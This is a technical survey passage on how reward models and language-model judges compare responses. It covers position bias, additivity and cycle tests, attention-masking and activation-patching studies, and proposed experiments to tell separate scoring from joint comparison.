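| Design | Passes for 11 responses | Effect of swapping two responses | Can represent cycles |
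|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 11 | reverses the log-odds exactly | no |
| General preference model | 11 | reverses the log-odds exactly | yes |
| Joint, all pairs in both orders | 110 | can change the verdict | yes |
| Joint, one run through the list in both orders | 20 | can change the verdict | yes |

The methods that make fewer comparisons work less well if the joint model's preferences contain a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the winner of each comparison goes on to face the next response, the order A, B, C ends with C as the winner, but the order B, C, A ends with A. *Think Before You Score* (2026) raises the related objection that, with only a few comparisons, a response's reward depends on which other responses it was compared with. The paper therefore uses pairs to train its reward model but separate scores to train the image generator.

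Sensitivity to order is a serious problem in joint models. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the reward model RRM-7B on one test of instruction following was 75.8% or 29.6%, depending on the order of the responses. Another model, RM-R1-7B, dropped from 81.8% to 69.9% on a different test when the order was reversed. *AesRM* (2026) reports that swapping the two videos in a pair reversed the preference of UniRM, a reward model for videos, for 29.89% of pairs on one benchmark and 10.44% on another.

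Developers usually shuffle the order of the two responses during training, which helps but doesn't guarantee consistency. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a joint model favored one position 50% of the time on average over training, but the rate fluctuated between batches until the developers added a correction for it. A model can also choose the first response half the time and still reverse its choice on many individual pairs when their order is swapped.

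Kirin shows how far order can distort a result. An earlier version of the study had reported an accuracy of 95.2% for a small evaluator, always with the preferred reply first. In a rerun, the evaluator scored 94.9% in that order and 19.2% in the other, because it chose whichever reply came first in 75.8% of pairs. Kirin separates the two influences by running both orders. Let s(A,B) be the score when A comes first, with positive values favouring the first reply. Then

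content part = ½ [s(A,B) − s(B,A)] and order part = ½ [s(A,B) + s(B,A)]

If s(A,B) is 3 and s(B,A) is 1, the model picks the first reply both times. The order part is 2, and the content part is 1 in favour of A. The evaluator's accuracy was 64.7% when judged by the content part alone.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) also tests each pair in both orders, but counts a disagreement as a tie. Averaging accuracy over the two orders is less informative, because every inconsistent pair counts as half correct. A model that is right in both orders on 60% of pairs and inconsistent on the rest scores 80%, the same as a consistent model that is right on 80%.

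### What the verdicts alone can reveal

Suppose a researcher can see a model's verdicts but not its design. Let f(A,B) be the log-odds that A beats B. In a Bradley-Terry model, f(A,B) = r(A) − r(B), which is additive, so its mixed difference is zero for any four responses. Three responses are enough for a test. Setting x = A, x' = C, y = B and y' = C in the formula for the mixed difference gives

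f(A,B) − f(C,B) − f(A,C) + f(C,C)

If swapping two responses reverses the sign of f, then f(C,C) is zero and the expression equals f(A,B) + f(B,C) + f(C,A), the sum of the log-odds around the triangle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) cites the result that this sum is zero for every triangle exactly when differences between the responses' individual scores explain all the preferences.

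The additivity test, which checks whether the sum is zero, can give a different result from the cycle test, which checks whether A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

| Source of the preferences | f(A,B) | f(B,C) | f(A,C) | Triangle sum | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 2, 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | no |
| The same scores, with log-odds capped at 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | no |
| The same scores plus a cyclic part of 1 per pair | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | no |
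| Vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 2.60 | yes |

The row with a cyclic part is based on an example by Singh and Davidov. Its preferences still form a ranking because the ranking part outweighs the cyclic part, so only the additivity test detects it. But additivity also fails in the capped row, where each response has a single score and only the conversion of scores into log-odds is different. A nonzero sum therefore rules out the Bradley-Terry formula, while a cycle rules out any rule by which the response with the higher score wins.

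A cycle of preferences doesn't rule out separate encoding, because the general preference model encodes each response separately and can still produce cycles. Zhang and colleagues proved that vectors of 2k numbers can reproduce any table of log-odds between k responses, provided that swapping two responses reverses the sign. So if the vectors can be any length, no finite set of such preferences can prove that a model reads the responses together. Some patterns do become informative when the length is limited. For example, a cycle plus a response that beats all its members rules out the general preference model with two numbers per response.

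Passing the additivity test doesn't prove separate scoring either. Suppose response A has 3 points for accuracy and 1 for clarity, and response B has 1 and 2. One joint network totals each response's points and subtracts B's total from A's, 4 − 3 = 1. Another compares the responses on accuracy as soon as it has encoded that quality, then on clarity, and adds the differences, 2 + (−1) = 1. The two networks give the same result for every pair and pass every additivity test, but only the first scores each response before comparing them.

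The first version of Kirin's study claimed that Ouro stores preference as a comparison between replies, but the same ambiguity undermined this claim. A linear classifier trained on the difference between two replies' vectors was right 84.5% of the time, while one trained on single replies was right only 21.75% of the time. This contrast couldn't support the claim, because a linear function of a difference is always a difference of two separate scores. The figures were also wrong, because data from the same pair had ended up in both the training and test sets. After Kirin corrected this and other errors, the two classifiers ranked pairs with accuracies of 61.5% and 60.8%.

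### False cycles

Noise can produce cycles even in a model that gives each response a single score. If three responses are equally good and each verdict is a coin toss, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Even with scores of 2, 1 and 0, about 13% of sets of three independently sampled verdicts form a cycle. When a model's verdicts vary from run to run, counting cycles is therefore not enough to show that it lacks such scores.

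The direction of the cycles is more informative. If the verdicts are independent, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is e^(triangle sum) times as likely as the reverse cycle. For a Bradley-Terry model the sum is zero, so both cycles are equally likely (about 6.4% each with scores of 2, 1 and 0). For the vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, one cycle occurs 35% of the time and the reverse cycle 2.6%. A researcher can sample the same three comparisons many times and check whether one direction is more common. If the model outputs log-odds directly, the researcher can compute the triangle sum from them and avoid sampling noise.

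Repeating comparisons in the same order doesn't remove order effects. Suppose a joint model gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 and adds 1.5 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. A researcher who runs A before B, B before C and C before A gets log-odds of 2, 2 and 0.5 in favor of the first response. Repeated runs give the same cycle every time, with a triangle sum of 4.5. Running both orders and keeping Kirin's content part gives 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which add up to zero. The mixed difference for four responses also removes a constant bonus if x and x' always come first and y and y' always second, but it doesn't remove a bonus that varies from pair to pair, so running both orders is the safer check.

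## Whether language-model judges score each response before comparing

A general-purpose chatbot can do much of a reward model's job without special training. Developers put two responses into one prompt and ask the chatbot, called a language-model judge in this role, which is better. As with the joint reward models, the design doesn't require the judge to finish scoring one response before it considers the other.

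### What one-way attention allows

In a typical prompt, used in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the responses are labelled "Choice 1" and "Choice 2", and the judge must choose the one that is better in some respect, such as coherence. Most judges are decoders, so the vectors of the first response, A, can't depend on the second, B, while B's vectors can depend on A.

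In this prompt, the question comes after both responses. The vectors of A and B are therefore the same whether the question asks about coherence or surprise, and the judge can apply the criterion only at later tokens. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) makes a similar point about multiple-choice questions, where the vectors of options placed before the relevant passage can't depend on it. A prompt that states the criterion first lets the judge assess each response while reading it.

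Within these limits, a judge could work in at least three ways. In the earlier example, A has 3 points for accuracy and 1 for clarity, and B has 1 for accuracy and 2 for clarity.

| Judge | A's tokens hold | B's tokens hold | Last token computes A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 4 | 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Feature by feature | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (3 − 1) + (1 − 2) = 1 |
| B relative to A | (3, 1) | (−2, 1) | −(−2 + 1) = 1 |

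All three prefer A by one point, even if B comes first. So one-way attention makes the relative judge process the two responses differently, but this doesn't have to bias its verdicts.

### The same responses judged alone and together

If a judge gave each response a score that didn't depend on the other response, then compared the scores, it would pick the same winner whether it read the responses in one prompt or two. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) compared having the judge rate each response alone, with the higher rating winning, to having it read both and choose. The ordinary test set had 1,131 human judgements of pairs of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench dataset. The adversarial set had 319 pairs from LLMBar, in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't. The table gives the percentage agreement with human choices.

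| Judge | Ordinary, alone | Ordinary, together | Adversarial, alone | Adversarial, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

Reading the responses together helps on ordinary pairs and hurts on adversarial ones. (The table omits Llama-3.1-8B because the study gives two different figures for it in the joint setting.) Part of the gain on ordinary pairs may come from the rating scale, because whole-number ratings often tie. But on 358 other chat pairs, where Jeong and colleagues used finer ratings and allowed no ties, joint reading still scored 12.3 points higher for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 3.6 points higher for GPT-4o.

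The scores these judges give to responses shown alone therefore don't fully account for their verdicts on pairs, but the verdicts could still be differences between other separate scores. Suppose response A gets 3 points for following the instruction and 1 for polish, and response B gets 1 and 4. A judge that gives polish half weight scores them 3.5 and 3, so A wins. If the pairwise prompt leads it to give polish full weight, the scores become 4 and 5, and B wins, even though the judge still scores each response separately. Jeong and colleagues suggest that direct comparison draws attention to superficial qualities, which is compatible with either this kind of reweighting or comparison feature by feature.

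A model that can read both responses may still compare them poorly. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that, in two artificial tasks, models learned to use information about rival candidates when training specifically required it, and that some designs carried this over to new inputs better than others. The benefit of seeing both responses together also varies between judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that GPT-4o was more accurate on RewardBench when it picked a winner from both responses (90.5%) than when it rated them separately (88.0%), while Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate with separate ratings (79.3% against 74.2%).

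Scoring each response separately can also predict judges' verdicts on pairs fairly well. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, collected the verdicts of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs. They trained a small network to predict each judge's choices by scoring one response at a time, using vectors from a separate embedding model. Features from this network predicted the verdicts with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The remaining errors could come from interactions between the responses or from details that the embedding model doesn't capture. Because the network was trained to match the judges' choices, its accuracy doesn't show how the judges reach them.

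### Verdicts that change with the order

Order effects persist in recent models. In the same data, where the order was random, GPT-5.1 preferred the second response in 53.1% of pairs, Gemini 3 Flash in 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 61.2%. More verdicts depend on the order than these percentages suggest. Averaged across both orders, a pair contributes 50% if the same response wins both times and 100% if the second response wins both times. If repeated runs gave the same verdict, an average of 61.2% therefore implies that the verdict would depend on the order for at least 22% of pairs.

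*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench with each pair of responses in both orders, and measured how far the first response's win rate was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, and was generally smaller for reasoning models and the strongest commercial models. These measurements predate the newest flagship models.

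A judge that scores responses separately can produce order effects if it adds a bonus for position. Suppose it adds 0.5 to the second response's score. The better response wins in either order if the two are 1 point apart, but whichever comes second wins if they are 0.2 apart. Order should therefore matter most for responses of similar quality. Shi and colleagues found this pattern, in research cited by *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), but a relative judge with the same bonus would show it too.

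If the bonus is constant, all reversals should also favour the same position. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested this indirectly by counting summary pairs whose verdict changed with the order. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the summary shown second won both times in 794 of 908 such pairs, the one shown first won both times in only one, and the rest had mixed results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs, and the summary shown second won both times in 68 and the one shown first in 38. The Claude Haiku results fit a constant bonus well. For DeepSeek, either the bonus must vary from pair to pair or the verdicts must contain random variation, and neither would rule out scoring each summary separately.

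### Hiding one response from the other

An attention mask can show whether order effects depend on one response attending to the other. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses such a mask as a baseline for its own method, PINE. The mask acts as an attention knockout between the responses: tokens in the second response can't attend to the first, but later tokens can attend to both. PINE instead lets each response attend to the other. It also reassigns their positions according to how strongly they attend to each other, so their order in the prompt no longer affects the output. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent, first with the better response placed first and then with it placed second.

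| Judge and test | Normal | Second can't attend to first | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, all tests | 67.5 / 66.3 | 56.3 / 65.8 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 80.3 / 66.0 | 43.7 / 66.7 | 73.4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, all tests | 61.4 / 59.6 | 61.3 / 52.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, reasoning | 62.1 / 54.3 | 60.7 / 44.1 | 63.0 |

When a judge is prevented from accessing response A while encoding response B, their order still strongly biases it. On reasoning, blocking this access widens the gap between the two orders from 14 to 23 points for Llama, reversing its direction, and from 8 to 17 points for Qwen. The remaining effect must come from the positions of the responses or from how later tokens use them.

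The mask also lowers accuracy. Averaged over the two orders, Llama's score on reasoning falls from 73.2% to 55.2%, and Qwen's from 58.2% to 52.4%. These judges may normally use B's access to A to find small differences between two pieces of code or two calculations. But neither judge was trained with the mask, so some of the loss may come from the disruption itself.

The Chat-Hard category, which contains many LLMBar pairs, seems to show the reverse. With the mask, the average rises from 42.0% to 45.2% for Llama and from 41.7% to 46.6% for Qwen. This would fit the idea that comparison encourages superficial preferences, but it would also fit a loss of information, because a judge that does worse than chance moves towards 50% when its verdicts become more random.

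Wang and colleagues report that PINE raises Llama's accuracy on reasoning by 8.1 points over normal judging with the responses in random order. However, they put accuracy in random order at 65.3%, which is lower than in either fixed order, when it should fall between the two. PINE gains only 0.2 points over the average of the fixed orders, though it does guarantee the same verdict in both.

*When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to replacing a response's internal encoding. At every layer, a decoder stores the vectors that later tokens need to attend to earlier ones. Four copies of Llama-3.2-3B each answered a question, and a fifth copy, the judge, had to choose the best answer and give a final one. Normally the judge reads all four answers itself. To save computation, Liang and colleagues instead gave it the vectors that each copy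 had stored while writing, adjusted only for position. The table shows the results when the copies had answered independently.

| Test | Final answer correct, normal | Final answer correct, stored vectors | Same response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 67.3% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 49.0% | 61.4% | 26.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 28.6% | 41.0% | 39.8% |

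With four responses, two judges choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. The judge's choices therefore depend heavily on something missing from the separate encodings. The missing factor might be interaction between the responses, but each stored encoding also followed a different prompt, so it lacked the judge's instructions. The collapse on GSM8K suggests that the transplant did more than remove a comparison. Agreement is also a strict measure if several responses reach the same correct answer, because the choice among them is then arbitrary and a small disturbance can change it.

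Liang and colleagues addressed the first problem by letting the judge read everything itself and blocking only the attention between responses. They conclude that this attention is crucial for preserving the judge's original choices. This is the best evidence that a judge uses one response while it encodes another, although it comes from small models that choose among four responses. It doesn't show what information from the earlier responses reaches the later responses' tokens. While encoding a later response, the judge might use an overall score, particular features or just context from the earlier ones, and only some of these uses would count as comparing.

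### Judging and formatting

The most detailed study of judges' internals separates two stages, but they are not scoring each response and then comparing them. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) examines why judges give inconsistent answers when the answer format changes. For instance, Gemma-3-12B rates two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answers "No" when asked whether they are similar.

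The study covers five tasks and five models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. Two of the tasks are judging how similar two sentences are and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The other three concern grammar, the sentiment of reviews and the quality of chatbot responses.

For each task, the team wrote pairs of equal-length prompts that called for opposite judgements. They ranked the connections between components using a form of attribution patching that also covers connections between different token positions. They then restored the highest-ranked connections in the run with the opposite judgement. In 21 of 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all the difference in rating, while restoring random connections recovered almost none.

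Next, they traced each task both as a rating from 1 to 5 and as a choice between labels such as "yes" and "no". They call the shared components the Latent Evaluator and the rest Task Formatters. On the grammar task, Gemma-3-12B used three attention heads for both formats, nine only for the rating and five only for the label. Across tasks, the shared components are mainly in the middle to late layers.

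Feldhus and colleagues set the evaluator's components to zero to test whether it is specific to judging. Ratings collapsed on every task they tested. They also measured the damage to factual knowledge and compared it with the damage from removing the same number of random components. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Intact | Evaluator removed | Random components removed |
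|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78 | 48 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 47 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88 | 85 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79 | 82 | 80 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79 | 18 | 56 |

In four models, removing the evaluator hurts factual knowledge no more than removing random components does, and sometimes clearly less. The exception is Gemma-3-12B, where removing just the evaluator's three attention heads lowers scores on three sets of knowledge questions by 14 to 18 points. Two of the four failures in the restoring test also occur in that model. Removing random components is a more convincing control for knowledge than for judging, because in the two smallest models it reduces medical knowledge to the level of guessing and so would probably ruin their judgements too.

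Feldhus and colleagues also copied the evaluator's activations from a prompt that led to a rating of 5 into a prompt that would normally lead to "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this reversed at least 99% of verdicts on both sentence-pair tasks and on chatbot responses. In the other four models, it reversed at most 4.2% of verdicts about whether one sentence follows from another. Results for sentence similarity varied, with 97% of verdicts reversed in Gemma-3-27B and 5% in Qwen2.5-14B. The team argues that the formatters in these four models reject the copied pattern, but acknowledges that the pattern itself may depend on the format. Even where copying reversed verdicts, it may also have transferred the content of the favourable text, because the evaluator in their sentence-similarity example includes early feed-forward layers that encode the input.

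Even if the split between evaluator and formatter is real, it doesn't separate scoring from comparing. When the input is two sentences, the evaluator outputs their similarity, which already requires comparing them, and the formatter only turns that into "3" or "No". In a pairwise judge, the evaluator could encode both responses, score them and subtract one score from the other, and the formatter would only write "A" or "B". All three judges in the opening example could have the same evaluator and formatter.

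Other patching studies of judges do not vary the rival response either. *Beyond Scores* (2026) patches judges that rate a single summary. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) includes prompts with two documents, but it changes the role that the prompt assigns to the model, not the documents.

### Compression followed by comparison

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, makes a direct claim about the order. The study covers 14 decoders and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, including versions rewritten as choices between two candidates. At each layer, Eliasof computed the covariance between every pair of token vectors and summarised the resulting table by its effective rank. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total variation along the table's independent directions, then

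effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. In all 14 models, the effective rank falls to a minimum in the middle layers and then rises. After the minimum, the patterns of covariance among the options and between the question and the options vary with the type of task. Eliasof concludes that the models first compress the prompt and then compare the options.

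Covariance has the same weakness as the similarity measures discussed earlier, because two options can have related vectors without any component comparing them. Eliasof also found the same profile when models write open-ended text, where there are no candidates to compare. So the rise in the later layers alone isn't evidence of comparison, though the patterns between options might still reflect it.

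The right answer becomes readable well after the minimum, but a preference also became readable late in the reward model Skywork, which makes no internal comparison. Changing one candidate's vectors around the minimum can shift which candidate the model prefers. This suggests that later layers use those vectors, but they could do so whether the vectors contained a separate encoding, a score or the result of a comparison with an earlier candidate.

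### Scores and biases in a judge's activations

Judges seem to encode finer information about response quality than their ratings show. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked 12 judges to rate single responses ten times each. Even the steadiest judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Ratings also tied often. On a five-point scale, Llama-3.3-70B gave the response GPT-4 preferred a strictly higher rating in 50.1% of pairs, and an equal or higher rating in 92.6%. Linear classifiers trained on a judge's activations just before it writes its rating gave finer scores, and recovered useful information when the judge's output probabilities were unreliable.

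Maiya and colleagues applied a similar method to pairwise judging. They completed each prompt twice, once stating that Choice 1 was better and once that Choice 2 was. They trained a linear classifier on the difference between the two final-token vectors. On MT-Bench, the classifier predicted human preferences with an F1 score of about 0.8, better than the models did when asked directly.

Girrbach's result shows that judges can represent the quality of one response when the prompt asks for it. Maiya's result shows that the preference between two responses is readable after the judge has processed both. Neither shows that a judge comparing two responses scores each one first. One could test this by training a classifier on single responses, applying it at the end of each response in a pairwise prompt, and checking whether the difference between its two outputs predicts the verdict. If it did,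 changing the activations along the classifier's direction would test whether the judge uses those scores.

Judges can also be biased when they rate a single answer. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven judges rate answers one at a time from 1 to 10, with and without cues that don't affect an answer's content, such as a label attributing it to GPT-2 or a note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful. In three open models, they found directions in the final token's activations that separate answers with these cues from the originals.

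Adding a bias direction to the judge's activations for an unmodified answer reproduced the biased rating, and subtracting it from the activations for an answer containing the biasing cue restored the original rating. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. The directions also helped predict which ratings would drop on three unseen benchmarks, with an AUC of 0.82 compared with about 0.63 for a method based on the text. Xu and colleagues fitted the directions only to cases where the cue had changed the rating by at least two points. They claim that the directions are sufficient to control the ratings, but not that the judge normally uses them to reach a biased rating.

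A biased verdict in a pairwise prompt could therefore come from a biased score for one response rather than a faulty comparison. Steering could help separate these two causes by applying the additivity test to edited activations. A researcher could shift response A's activations along a bias direction, pair A with several other responses and measure the change in log-odds. If the judge subtracts separate scores, the change should be the same for every pairing.

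### Assessments written before the verdict

Many judges write an assessment of each response before they choose. The assessment of response A can still draw on response B, as with the joint reward models that write an analysis, so these judges may not be scoring each response before comparing them.

Jeong and colleagues' method, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each response in a separate run, without seeing the other. The judge then reads both responses and both analyses before it chooses. As a control, the team had the judge write an individual analysis of each response in the same format, but with both responses in a single prompt. The table shows accuracy on the adversarial pairs.

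| Judge | No analysis | Analyses written in one joint prompt | PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.1 | 37.6 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.2 |

For the first two judges, nearly all of the improvement comes from hiding the other response during the analysis, and very little from writing about the responses one at a time. So the order in which these judges write about the responses is a poor guide to whether they assess them independently. Hiding the other response made no difference for GPT-4o. PREPAIR also lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by about three points for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.

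The verdict doesn't always follow from the written assessment either. Jeong and colleagues examined 100 wrong verdicts on adversarial pairs and found that in 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the weakness of the response it then chose. Two of the researchers assessed these cases by hand, and they note that focusing on the weaknesses of the worse response may have affected reliability. The judge may have given the flaw too little weight, or its choice may have been largely fixed before it started writing.

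Writing out reasoning still changes the computation, because each new token gives the network another pass to attend to everything before it. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, written reasoning reduced the accuracy gap between two prompt orders from 14.72 to 7.47 points. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that it also makes judges more certain. When GPT-4o rated single responses on RewardBench, the average spread of its rating probabilities was 0.103 without written reasoning and 0.039 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the score was the average rating weighted by these probabilities, judges were usually more accurate without written reasoning.

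By contrast, the smaller judges usually needed the reasoning when choosing a winner directly. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained specifically for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. The same model reached 80.9% when it wrote a score for each response in the joint prompt, with no other reasoning. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that the two scores serve as an intermediate step. If so, writing the scores before comparing helps the judge, but this doesn't show that the judge internally scores each response before comparing them when it answers immediately.

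A researcher could test how much a verdict depends on the judge's written assessments by swapping the assessments of A and B, leaving the responses in place, and letting the judge finish. If the verdict switches to the other response, the judge relies on what it has written. If the verdict stays the same, the judge reached it some other way, most likely by attending to the responses directly.

### An exchange test for judges

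No published study appears to have run the exchange test described earlier on a pairwise judge. To be informative, the test would have to exchange B's vectors between runs with different partners, because one-way attention already makes A's vectors identical across such runs.

As before, response A has 3 points for accuracy and 1 for clarity, and B has 1 for accuracy and 2 for clarity. Let A' be a worse response of the same length as A, with 1 point for each. All three judges prefer A to B by 1 point and B to A' by 1 point. A researcher would run the judge on A' and B, save B's vectors at every layer, and insert them into a run on A and B.

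| Judge | B's vectors from the run with A' | A's lead after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Feature by feature | (1, 2) | (3 − 1) + (1 − 2) = 1 |
| B relative to A | (0, 1) | −(0 + 1) = −1 |

Only the relative judge changes its verdict, because B's vectors still contain the comparison with A'. The exchange could be repeated with B's vectors from only the first k layers, letting the judge recompute the rest. This would show how early the dependence on A begins. The exchange must include the text between the two responses, since it can also carry information from A. The criterion should come before the responses so that the judge can score them as it reads.

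A changed verdict would not be conclusive, because B's tokens might only hold a copy of A's score for later use. The mixed difference can't always distinguish a copy from a comparison, since it is zero for both a copy and a plain subtraction. Blocking the last token's direct access to A would help. If the verdict stays the same, B's tokens contain the information about A that the judge requires, and the researcher can then examine whether they hold A's features, A's score or a difference.

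Distinguishing a comparison of overall scores from a feature-by-feature comparison requires another intervention. The researcher would look for a direction in B's vectors that represents its overall score and replace only that component with the value from a better or worse response. If, across many responses with different strengths, this has the same effect on the verdict as replacing the whole response, the judge compares overall scores. If the verdict also depends on how the same total is divided between accuracy and clarity, the judge compares more than overall scores.
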